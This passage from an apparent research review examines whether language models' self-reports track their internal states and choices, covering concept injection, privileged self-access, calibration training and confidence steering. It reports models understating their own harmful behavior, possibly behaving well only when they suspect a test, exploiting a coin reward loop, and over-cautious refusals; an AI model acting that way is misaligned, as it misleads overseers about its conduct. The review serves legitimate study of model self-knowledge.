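| The model itself | 47% | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Classifier given the subject and the false answer | 49% | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| Classifier given the true and the false answer | 50% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

The comparison is not quite even, since the classifiers learned from about 450 examples and the model from 30. It shows that the names alone contain enough information for the classifiers to do as well as the model, perhaps because models recall facts about common names more reliably, but the model may not have used that information.

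### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's experiment with concept injection avoids this problem, because it creates an internal state that the text does not reveal. The experimenter first records the model's activations while it processes a concept, such as bread, and subtracts its activations on neutral prompts. The difference is a vector v. While the model reads a later prompt, the experimenter changes its activations h at one layer to

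h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the injection. This is a form of activation steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. The prompt explains that the experimenter may inject "thoughts" and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.

Lindsey found that Claude models could sometimes detect an injected concept and name it. The models reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so they could not have inferred it from their own text. The experiment could confirm only the detection and the name, and Lindsey thought a model might be embellishing when it added that the thought felt "overly intense".

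Singh and colleagues accept that the model needs information from its activations to succeed at this task. But they object that "someone changed my activations" and "something unusual is going on" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that detects oddities in general would score as well as one that detects interventions on its activations.

They separated the two by adding trials that changed the prompt but not the activations. In this "gaslight" condition, the prompt told the model, for example, that it could not stop thinking about sushi, or that everything it said must relate to sushi. They ran it with 32 concepts on four open-weight models. They could not run it on Lindsey's Claude models, because people outside Anthropic have no access to the models' activations.

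When the only possible answers were "injected" and "not injected", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B reproduced Lindsey's result. They detected a fair share of the injections and rarely reported one when nothing had happened. But they also reported injections on gaslight trials. That alone would be weak evidence against their ability to detect injections, because a model that noticed the strange prompt could only report it by answering "injected".

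Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, for trials where the prompt had been manipulated, and told the models that each kind of trial would occur a third of the time. None of the four models could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection, including those that had reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers. Llama 3.1 8B, which had shown some ability to detect injections in the two-answer version, chose at random between injection and manipulated prompt. The results varied with the wording, and Qwen 2.5 72B almost never reported an injection even when there were only two answers.

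*Latent Introspection* (2026) replies that manipulating the prompt also changes the activations, so a model that mixes up the two kinds of trial may have access to its state but be confused about where the state came from. It also describes an experiment that injected a concept only during the first turn of a conversation. The written conversation was identical with and without the injection, yet under some prompts the model's later replies contained information about whether a concept had been injected and which one. Singh and colleagues concede that some prompts probably produce activations much like those of an injection. If so, no model could always tell the two apart.

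### Why accuracy is not enough

For Singh and colleagues, passing the test with three answers would not be enough to show introspection. They reserve that term for a second-order process, which represents something about the model's own representations, such as "my normal state has changed". A simple rule could make a model print "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of its activations passed a threshold. The rule could detect injections very accurately without representing them as anything. It would give the same answers as a real self-monitor, so accuracy can't distinguish the two.

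They also compare introspection with judging whether a film review is positive. A model uses its activations for that judgment, as it does for every task, and nobody thinks it is introspecting. A report that depends on the activations may likewise be an ordinary computation with an unusual subject. They would find the case for introspection more convincing if the suspected self-monitoring signal responded to many relevant kinds of abnormality and if other processes in the model used it, for example to hedge an answer or control behavior.

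This resembles Carruthers's objection to the animal experiments, that an animal can act on its uncertainty without thinking about that uncertainty. But a report can control a choice whether or not it comes from a second-order process. The argument matters more for whether the term "metacognition" applies, and for whether the report would stay accurate in situations its simple trigger does not cover.

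### What the models detect

Injections can disturb a model enough to make it answer "yes" more often in general, which would look like detection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested for this in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B by asking other questions during injections. They found little sign that injections made the models say "yes" more often to plain factual questions. But when the question resembled the introspection prompt, Qwen made many false claims. In 29 percent of its coherent replies at one setting, it said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was also as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself.

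Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the models detect injections, because at some layers reports about the model itself were clearly more common than any of these false claims. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 54 percent of the injections and Llama up to 32 percent. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. With so few trials, an underlying false-alarm rate of several percent could easily have produced no false alarms.

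The models were much worse at naming the concept, with a best rate of 14 percent for Qwen and 13 percent for Llama. "Apple" made up 75 percent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 percent. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept Lederman and Mahowald had injected. If the models had perceived the concept dimly, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

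Other evidence also separates detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. Qwen took about 12 words to produce a wrong guess but up to 43 to produce a right one. When the injection ended before Qwen began its reply, Qwen still detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often at the middle and later layers. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model detects that something has happened and then guesses what, while the continuing injection pushes it towards the right word. They compare this to the view of psychologists Nisbett and Wilson that people often invent explanations of their own mental processes.

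One of their controls bears on the claim that models detect oddities of any kind. They replaced the model's earlier reply "Ok." with a single word such as "Bread.", an odd reply in that context. Neither model then reported an injection when there was none. But one odd word is a much weaker disturbance than an order to think about nothing but bread, so the result is compatible with the gaslight experiment.

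### The circuits behind the reports

Singh and colleagues wanted evidence about mechanisms, and cited early work by Uzay Macar and colleagues as a first step. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar's team traced Gemma 3 27B's detection of injected concepts to two sets of features (patterns of activation). "Gate" features promote the answer "no" by default. "Evidence carrier" features in earlier layers respond to injections and suppress the gates, which makes a "yes" possible. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these suppress a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate processes in later layers.

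This circuit does not seem to come from imitating human writing. Gemma's base model, trained only to predict text, reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar's team then tested another model, OLMo, at different stages of its training. OLMo could not tell injections from controls after it learned to imitate good replies. It first did so after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favor the better one. When the team repeated this stage with shuffled preferences, the detection rate was only 0.6 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate, compared with 14.4 points when the preferences were not shuffled.

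Training can also hide what a model detects. Macar's team removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes the model refuse requests, on the theory that later training had taught it to deny having thoughts. Detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. A model that reports "no" may therefore still have a signal. If that signal also guided a choice, the choice could reflect information missing from the report.

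*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that requires a more specific answer. The model sees ten candidate tokens, and the experimenter injects a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to name the position or answer "none". Only the first token of the reply counts, so the model cannot use its own text as a cue. A tendency to say "yes" would not help it pick the right position. The table gives averages over six ways of labeling the positions.

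| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10 percent of the time. The figures are for concepts that the models had already located well in earlier trials, so performance on an average concept would be lower. The models also depended heavily on the labels. When shuffled digits labeled the positions, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13 percent of the trials without an injection.

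Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They found 32 "gate heads" that influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router heads", depending on the model, that help select which position it reports. To test these roles, they set the gate heads' outputs to those from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs to those from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3 to 5 percent. In a separate test, resetting the gate heads to their normal outputs suppressed the reports even when the router heads still carried the location.

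Two of their controls address the objection about general oddity. When they injected a random direction of the same size, the models named the position less accurately than chance, so the models were not detecting the size of the disturbance. The models also did poorly at locating the concept's word when it appeared in the text without an injection. Zou and colleagues also reject the choice between introspection and anomaly detection. They hold that a model has introspective access when it detects a change inside itself, provided that the report depends on the change, does not come from the text, and is not just the change translated directly into an answer.

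The circuit studies make it hard to deny that some reports depend on internal states, but I think they settle less than they seem to, because no one asked the model to use what it detected.

### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. The text and the model's weights determine its activations, so an observer with both could calculate them exactly. Researchers therefore compare the model with an observer who sees the same text and record of the model's behavior, but not its internal workings.

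Binder and colleagues introduced the usual test in 2024. They trained one model to predict its own behavior, and trained a second model to predict the first from the same data. The measure of privileged access is

accuracy of model A at predicting A − accuracy of model B at predicting A.

The comparison is best repeated with the models' roles reversed, because a model that simply learns better would predict both models better. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behavior better than the other model did. As they acknowledge, a model might do this by simulating its own answer, much as people may find out what they would say by starting to say it. That requires access to its own weights, but no monitoring of its internal state.

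*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song et al., 2025) applies a similar standard to Comșa and Shanahan's example of a model judging its own temperature. Four models wrote sentences at low and high temperatures and judged which setting had been used, and then other models judged it from the same prompts and sentences. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging that of other models. They probably inferred the temperature from the text, a behavioral cue available to any observer.

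Later results are mixed. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li and colleagues trained models to explain internal computations, including how an answer would change if an experimenter replaced some activations or removed part of the input. They report that models explained their own computations better than other models could explain them, even when the other models were more capable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behavior more than outside models' explanations did.

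*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage. The study trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how their behavior would change if the prompt were different. Training on prompts from real conversations transferred well to prompts from an automated auditing tool. But after the same training, the other model predicted each model's behavior just as well as the model itself did. An outsider could therefore learn the transferred knowledge equally well. A model may need privileged access to explain its activations but not to predict behavior that follows a visible pattern, which could account for some of the disagreement.

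Even if a model predicted its own choices clearly better than outsiders could, that would not show that its self-reports control those choices, because a common cause of both inside the model would produce the same advantage.

### Training models to know what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to improve self-reports directly. They asked a model a trivia question in one conversation and, in another, whether it knew the answer. A right answer earned 2 points with a "yes" and 1 with a "no", while a wrong answer earned 1 point with a "no" and none with a "yes". A model therefore gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose and claiming ignorance.

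The researchers made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the weights towards the changes that scored best. They used this instead of the standard training method because the score depends on two separate conversations.

Simple agreement between reports and answers is a poor measure of success, because a model that gets 90 percent of the questions right can reach 90 percent agreement by always saying "yes". Park and colleagues instead used

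d′ = z(share of "yes" when right) − z(share of "yes" when wrong),

where z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model whose reports are unrelated to its accuracy scores 0. From their figures for Qwen 2.5 3B, one can work out that before training it said "yes" on 23 percent of the questions it got right and 15 percent of those it got wrong, for a d′ of 0.29. After training, the shares were 71 and 31 percent, for a d′ of 1.02. That was slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.95, and GPT-5.2, at 0.94, although both answered far more questions correctly.

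The improvement carried over to other sets of questions and to languages other than English without further training. To test a new answer format, Park and colleagues dropped the separate question about knowledge and told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know. They counted how often its accuracy, its earlier "yes" or "no" and its use of "I don't know" all agreed. For the 3B model, the rate of agreement rose from 29 to 60 percent.

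This result comes closest to a transfer from words to choices, since "I don't know" is a form of abstention. But the measure is raw agreement, so part of the gain could come from the model saying "yes" or abstaining at a more suitable overall rate. The earlier "yes" or "no" was in a different conversation, so it could not have influenced the abstention. Training seems to have changed something both responses depend on.

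Another test used invented facts, so that the model could not judge its knowledge by how familiar a topic was from human writing. Park and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B facts about fictional events, then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. But raw agreement was only 49 percent. The model answered 51 percent of the questions correctly, so it would have scored the same by saying "no" every time. It therefore seems to have denied knowing nearly all the facts, including those it knew, and the higher d′ probably depends on a few "yes" answers.

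Training a model to abstain does not necessarily improve its self-reports. Park and colleagues also tried R-Tuning, an existing method for teaching a model to answer what it knows and decline the rest. The model's average precision, which measures success at that objective, rose from 15 to 93 percent, but the d′ of its self-reports (its answers to "do you know this?") fell from 0.44 to −0.24. R-Tuning also halved the model's accuracy, which complicates the comparison.

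### Carrying a report into a new choice

In the animal experiments, transfer meant using a learned choice in a new task. For example, monkeys that had learned to bet on their perceptual judgments went on to bet on their memory. A transfer test of whether a language model's self-reports control its choices would have to carry over the report. The model would learn to report a state in one task, and the report would then have to guide an unrelated choice that the model had not been trained to make.

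For example, an experimenter could train a model to write a made-up word whenever it is likely to get a trivia question wrong. Later, the model would write the word or leave it out before deciding whether to accept a penalty for a hint in a logic puzzle. A made-up word is better than "unsure" because human writing links "unsure" with caution, and a model might imitate that link without learning anything about itself. The experimenter would also have to add or remove the word on some trials. If the model's decisions changed with the word, the report would be influencing them. If they stayed the same, an internal state probably produced both the word and the decision.

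None of the studies described here ran this test. Two found transfer in the opposite direction, from trained choices to self-reports. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky decisions, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to weigh the features of a decision by random amounts, which the models could not have guessed from human writing, and the models reported those weights accurately.

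## Comparing what models say with what they choose

Another way to test self-reports is to ask a model what it prefers or how it would act, then observe its choices in a separate conversation. The report is not in the context when the model chooses, so any reliable agreement must come from a common cause. The comparison can still show whether a self-report predicts a choice and, with the right control, whether the report contains information specific to the model that gave it.

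### Motivation and task choice

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do tasks ranging from explaining code to counting from 1 to 1 billion. Each model rated every task twice, and the two ratings correlated at 0.88 on average.

In other sessions, the researchers showed each model pairs of tasks and told it to pick one and carry it out. They presented each pair twice. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task, on average, about 12 points higher than the other. When it switched, the two ratings did not differ significantly.

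The link between ratings and choices was reliable but could be weak. In every model, each additional point of difference in ratings raised the log-odds of choosing the higher-rated task by at least 0.016. At 0.016 per point, the probability of choosing a task rated 50 points higher would be 1 / (1 + e^(−0.016 × 50)) = 0.69 if nothing else influenced the choice.

Nahum and colleagues also added short framings to the tasks. Promising a reward of 1,000 dollars raised a task's rating and made models choose it more often, while calling the task futile lowered its rating and made models avoid it. Each framing therefore changed both the report and the choice, though these took place in separate sessions. The task itself can also be a common cause of both. Its category alone explained 68 percent of the variation in ratings, and most people could guess that a model would rate explaining code above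 counting to a billion.

### Stated interests in a virtual environment

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave three Claude models a wider choice. They first asked each model 300 times, in three wordings, what it would like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness, while Sonnet 3.7 more often named AI and creativity.

They then placed each model in a text-based environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. The letters in one room matched the model's stated interests. The other rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour of all four, the model could move between rooms and choose which letters to read.

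In two further conditions, after the model had read four letters, entering a room either cost or earned coins. In the cost condition, the model had 200 coins, and entry cost 20 for the preferred room, 2 for the room with criticism and 10 for the others. In the reward condition, the preferred room paid 2 coins, the room with criticism paid 20 and the others paid 10. Each model went through ten sessions per condition.

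The table shows the share of letters that each model read in two of the rooms, calculated from average letter counts. A model with no preference would read 25 percent of its letters in each room.

| Model | Condition | Preferred topics | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Free | 43% | 19% |
| Opus 4 | Cost | 36% | 24% |
| Opus 4 | Reward | 33% | 30% |
| Sonnet 4 | Free | 56% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4 | Cost | 28% | 26% |
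| Sonnet 4 | Reward | 25% | 46% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Free | 26% | 24% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Cost | 27% | 23% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Reward | 19% | 49% |

Opus 4 read more letters about its stated interests than of any other kind in every condition. Sonnet 4 did so when exploring freely, but this preference nearly disappeared when rooms cost coins, and it favored the highest-paying room when rooms paid coins. Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference for its stated interests even when it could explore freely.

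The coins are a poor measure of how strong a preference was. A model paid only to enter a room, so it could spend 20 coins once and read all 20 letters there, but Sonnet 4 did not understand this. In the reward condition, a model could collect coins by going in and out without reading anything, and Sonnet 3.7 earned an average of 1,150 coins this way in ten minutes. Tagliabue and Dung never told the models what the coins were for. Both Sonnet models also got stuck in loops, sometimes because they wrongly believed they had read every letter.

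The models wrote diary entries and sometimes commented on their plans, so some self-reports were already in the context when they chose. Sonnet 4 occasionally wrote that it would visit another room but then kept reading in the same one. Tagliabue and Dung could not tell whether the model or their setup caused this.

### Traits of 25 models

Personality questionnaires have generally predicted models' behavior poorly, possibly because psychologists wrote them for people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) avoided this problem by writing 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The answers grouped into five stable traits.

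To measure behavior, Contreras gave the models 20 ordinary requests and collected 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five traits, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table shows how well the tested models' average scores from different sources agreed.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human and model ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
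| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference (withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness (refuses, acts cautiously) | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 | |

People and judge models agreed fairly well about which models were cautious or opinionated, but the models' self-descriptions barely matched the human ratings. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

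Noise in the human ratings cannot explain this. Two measures can correlate at most at

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

The self-reports were almost perfectly stable, so the limit for guardedness was about 0.78, but the observed correlation was −0.14. Verbosity is a partial exception because its correlation of 0.40 is fairly strong against a limit of only about 0.55. With just 25 models, however, the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70.

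Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by judge models but only at 0.18 with ratings by people. Contreras considers this only suggestive because it rests on a single test with a p-value of 0.04. If language models share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, that idea could influence both how they describe themselves and how they judge other models. Nahum and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.33 between reported motivation and performance, but this result warrants caution for the same reason, since a language model graded the performance.

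### What an outsider would have said

Even a self-report that predicts behavior well may contain no self-knowledge. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes this argument about people, reviewing evidence that they often misreport why they did something. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

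Their most useful control was to ask outsiders the same questions. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a file about a job applicant. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during an interview. The readers judged the applicant's intelligence, likability, sympathy for clients and flexibility, and then said how much each fact had influenced each judgment. The experimenters measured each fact's actual influence by comparing the average judgments of readers who had and had not been given it. Observers who never saw the file also estimated how such facts would influence their own judgments.

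| Judgment | Readers' reports and true influence | Readers' reports and observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The observers' estimates for intelligence correlated at 0.98 with the true influence, so the readers' accurate reports on that judgment need not reflect self-knowledge. The observers were about as inaccurate as the readers on the other three judgments. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on common beliefs about what influences such judgments. They proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

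A tie does not prove that the readers failed to look inward, since they might have done so and found what the observers guessed. But looking inward would not explain why readers and observers made such similar mistakes about liking. Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that people can never report their mental processes accurately, and they acknowledged that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

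They suggested a version of this control for experts. Researchers who ask a stockbroker how much weight she gives to a company's earnings should also ask how much weight the average stockbroker gives them. If her answer about the average broker predicts her own decisions just as well, her answer about herself shows no special self-knowledge.

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but they knew of no research program continuing its work. Research on language models has since revived the comparison between self-reports and outsiders' judgments, including in Binder and colleagues' tests of privileged access.

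### Asking about AI systems in general

*Strangers to Themselves* uses a question equivalent to the one about the average stockbroker. The researchers measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. They divided each evaluation into conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, the conditions were academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed.

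They then asked each model how often, out of 100 such situations, it would behave that way, and asked the same about capable AI agents in general. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, so it shows whether a model can predict in which conditions it is more likely to misbehave. A model that gives the same number for every condition scores zero.

| Source of the prediction | Given a description | Given the exact test questions |
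|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself | +0.10 | +0.35 |

Showing models the exact questions helped, but asking a model about itself had no detectable advantage over asking the general question. The general question scored higher when models saw the exact questions, but by a margin small enough to be chance. When models saw a description instead, the general question's lead depended on the wording. In a follow-up with six models, the researchers removed "you" from the description as well, and both questions scored close to zero.

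One objection is that a model may answer the general question by imagining what it would do itself. Both answers would then draw on self-knowledge, so they would be equally accurate. There is some evidence that this happens. When models predicted how other named models would do on knowledge questions, their predictions fitted their own results (+0.28) better than the named models' results (+0.21).

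The objection does not explain why other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior at least as well as its own answers did, even though those models had no access to its activations or weights. When the researchers compared each model's answers with every model's behavior, the answers fit the model's own behavior at +0.27 and other models' behavior at +0.25.

There was also something for a self-aware model to know. If r is the correlation between a model's behavior and the average behavior of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, then

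share of behavior specific to the model = 1 − (r / c)².

For instance, if r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be 0.56. The actual share was about 0.04 for knowledge questions, because models find the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 for breaking an airline's rules when a customer pushed for it. The self-reports' failure is therefore more informative in the airline test, where each model had its own pattern.

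Predictions based on the exact questions still had a partial correlation of 0.12 with behavior after the researchers controlled for the average behavior of other models, which may reflect a small amount of self-knowledge. Some of the correlation could come from reading the questions carefully, which an outsider could also do.

### Understating harmful behavior

Models usually give more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehavior, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. On knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so they were not just giving lower numbers.

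The gap seems to arise because the two questions prompt different kinds of answers. When asked what it would do, a model often states a policy, such as "I would not", and answers exactly 0. The same model is more likely to estimate a frequency when the question is about AI agents in general. In the follow-up with six models, 72 percent of answers about the model itself were exactly 0, compared with 49 percent of answers about AI agents in general.

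Models can deny a behavior more strongly when asked about it more explicitly. One evaluation tested whether models would choose an answer they believed was wrong because it earned more points. Given a general description, a Gemini model predicted that it would do so 75 percent of the time on average. When the question stated what the test measured, the model's prediction fell to 0 percent.

Asking models about themselves was sometimes more accurate than asking about AI agents in general. On that same test, models' predictions about themselves were 2 points too low on average, while those about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, however, predictions from a description were 19 points too low for the models themselves and 7 points too low for AI agents in general. A model's statement that it would not do something harmful therefore gives a developer little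 reassurance.

### Why the results differ

Stated preferences fail to predict some choices, so the type of self-report cannot fully explain why the results above are positive for preferences but negative for traits and predicted conduct. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' stated choices between outcomes. These rankings predicted further stated choices with 94 percent accuracy, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used stated preferences to predict choices in the final round of several games, where planning ahead no longer matters. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would take for itself.

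A more important difference is what the researchers compared. Nahum and colleagues asked whether one model prefers some tasks to others, and the model could answer from common knowledge about the tasks. Contreras asked which of 25 models is the most cautious, and general knowledge about tasks or AI models doesn't distinguish one model from another. Models that rely on the same general belief that AI models are cautious will all call themselves cautious. Contreras's design therefore removes much of the agreement between self-reports and choices that an outsider could have predicted, and very little agreement remained.

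Answers to specific questions also predict behavior better than answers to general ones. In Nahum and colleagues' study, models rated the same tasks that they later chose between. Contreras's questionnaire asked about broad tendencies, and he measured behavior from replies to 20 requests where models could show those tendencies but did not have to. The question format can also change what models say about the same trait. Contreras measured the traits with both direct statements and short scenarios, and the two formats produced unrelated rankings of the 25 models, with an average correlation of −0.07.

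*Strangers to Themselves* found a similar divide between predicting a single reply and predicting a general tendency. Training Llama 3.3 70B to predict features of its next reply, such as the second word, raised its accuracy from 46 to 74 percent but hardly improved its predictions of how often it would misbehave. The paper suggests that a model computes something about its next reply while reading the prompt, whereas no single run contains its average behavior over many situations.

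Asking a model to compare situations can help when asking for a rate leads it to deny misbehaving. When the researchers described two situations and asked in which one the model was more likely to misbehave, the score was +0.22, compared with +0.04 for stated rates. A model can make this comparison without admitting to any particular rate. When the researchers used the exact test questions instead of descriptions, comparisons scored +0.22 and stated rates +0.24, so asking for a comparison does not always help.

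The measured gap between words and choices also depends on which answers a model is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they put first, then had them choose between actions in dilemmas where values conflicted. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its stated and chosen rankings of 16 values correlated at about 0.2. When it could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the questions about values, the correlation rose to about 0.7 because the weak preferences dropped out. When models could give such answers in the dilemmas too, many avoided choosing so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. A gap may therefore arise partly because a model was forced to state a preference it did not have.

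An unreliable measure of behavior can hide a real link between self-reports and behavior, so a low correlation means little without an estimate of the noise. Contreras and *Strangers to Themselves* both provide one. In *Strangers to Themselves*, even the predictions based on exact questions typically reached only 27 percent of the highest correlation possible given the noise. Tagliabue and Dung ran ten sessions per condition, so their results are much less precise, especially for the Sonnet models, which spent part of their time in loops.

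Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognizes a test. In one evaluation, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never blackmailed anyone or took the other harmful actions, so there was no variation to predict. They may be safe in such situations, or they may have noticed that the situations were artificial. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its behavior in the test will contradict an honest report of its ordinary conduct and match a flattering one. *Strangers to Themselves* lists this among the problems its controls do not address. In Tagliabue and Dung's pilot sessions, Opus 4 often suggested that the environment was a test, but it stopped doing so in the main experiment.

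### What a correlation leaves open

When a model's reports and choices agree across separate conversations, the observer control can narrow down their common cause. If outside observers predict the choices as well as the model's reports do, there is no need to assume an internal state that only the model can report. If the model's reports predict the choices better, the common cause is probably specific to the model.

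If a model's report disagrees with its choices, the report is a poor predictor, but the same words could still affect a choice if they were in the context. Suppose a model says on a questionnaire that it would accept none of 100 risky bets, whatever their kind. In separate conversations, it accepts 40 percent of bets on sports and 80 percent of bets on stocks. Its report is the same for both kinds, so the correlation score is zero. But if an experimenter wrote "I do not take risky bets" before each choice, the model's acceptance rate for each kind might fall by 30 percentage points.

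Most of these studies keep reports and choices apart to prevent the reports from influencing the choices. *Strangers to Themselves* assumes that asking a model about its behavior does not change that behavior. This assumption makes sense for measuring self-knowledge, but it rules out the influence that a test of control would have to look for.

Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, and presented the dilemmas again. The correlation between stated and chosen rankings rose slightly in a few models but fell in many others, including the Claude models. These changes suggest that the ranking affected the models' choices, though it did not reliably make them match the ranking. A ranking in a system prompt also works partly as an instruction, and any long list of values might have had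 a similar effect. In an earlier study by Liu and colleagues, the technique improved agreement by about 23 percent with three values but only 4 percent with six, so a short report may guide choices better than a long one.

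## Changing internal states and observing words and choices

If a model abstains because of an internal state of doubt, changing that state should change how often it abstains. Researchers can test this with activation steering, but it is hard to know what the altered activations represent. A steering direction that makes the model abstain more often could represent doubt about the answer, or only a tendency to choose the abstain option.

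### Confidence with and without the option to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an experiment in four phases. They measured models' confidence, let the models abstain, steered one model, and told the models how confident they had to be to answer. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones.

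In the first phase, the models had to answer, as animals do on forced trials. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option. These probabilities were too high, so the researchers divided the scores used to compute them by a constant, which they had fitted on separate questions to make confidence match accuracy. This doesn't change the ranking of the answers. For GPT-4o the constant was 4.1. If one answer scores 4.1 points above each of the other three, the division lowers its probability from e^4.1 / (e^4.1 + 3) = 0.95 to e / (e + 3) = 0.48. In a separate run, each model also rated its confidence in its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

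In the second phase, the models could also abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1 percent, compared with 63.7 percent when it had to answer everything.

Kumaran and colleagues then predicted abstention in the second phase from confidence in the first, using the logistic model

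P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. For GPT-4o, at average difficulty, the fitted curve is roughly σ((0.77 − confidence) / 0.2). It gives a 79 percent chance of abstaining at a confidence of 0.5, 50 percent at 0.77 and 34 percent at 0.9, so GPT-4o had a soft threshold rather than a strict cutoff.

The difficulty score was the share of 20 GPT-4o runs, with the answer options shuffled, that got the question right. Kumaran and colleagues also controlled for how closely Wikipedia text matched the question and for ten numbers that summarized the question's meaning. In GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as any of these controls. In Gemma, the model they later steered, difficulty still clearly predicted abstention after they accounted for confidence.

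### Steering Gemma

To find a direction for steering, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma's activations from the second phase, at the last token before its reply. For each question that Gemma had answered correctly, they calculated the margin

m = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining.

They averaged the activations on 25 high-margin questions and on 25 low-margin questions, then subtracted the low-margin average from the high-margin one. Adding the resulting vector should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should make Gemma less so.

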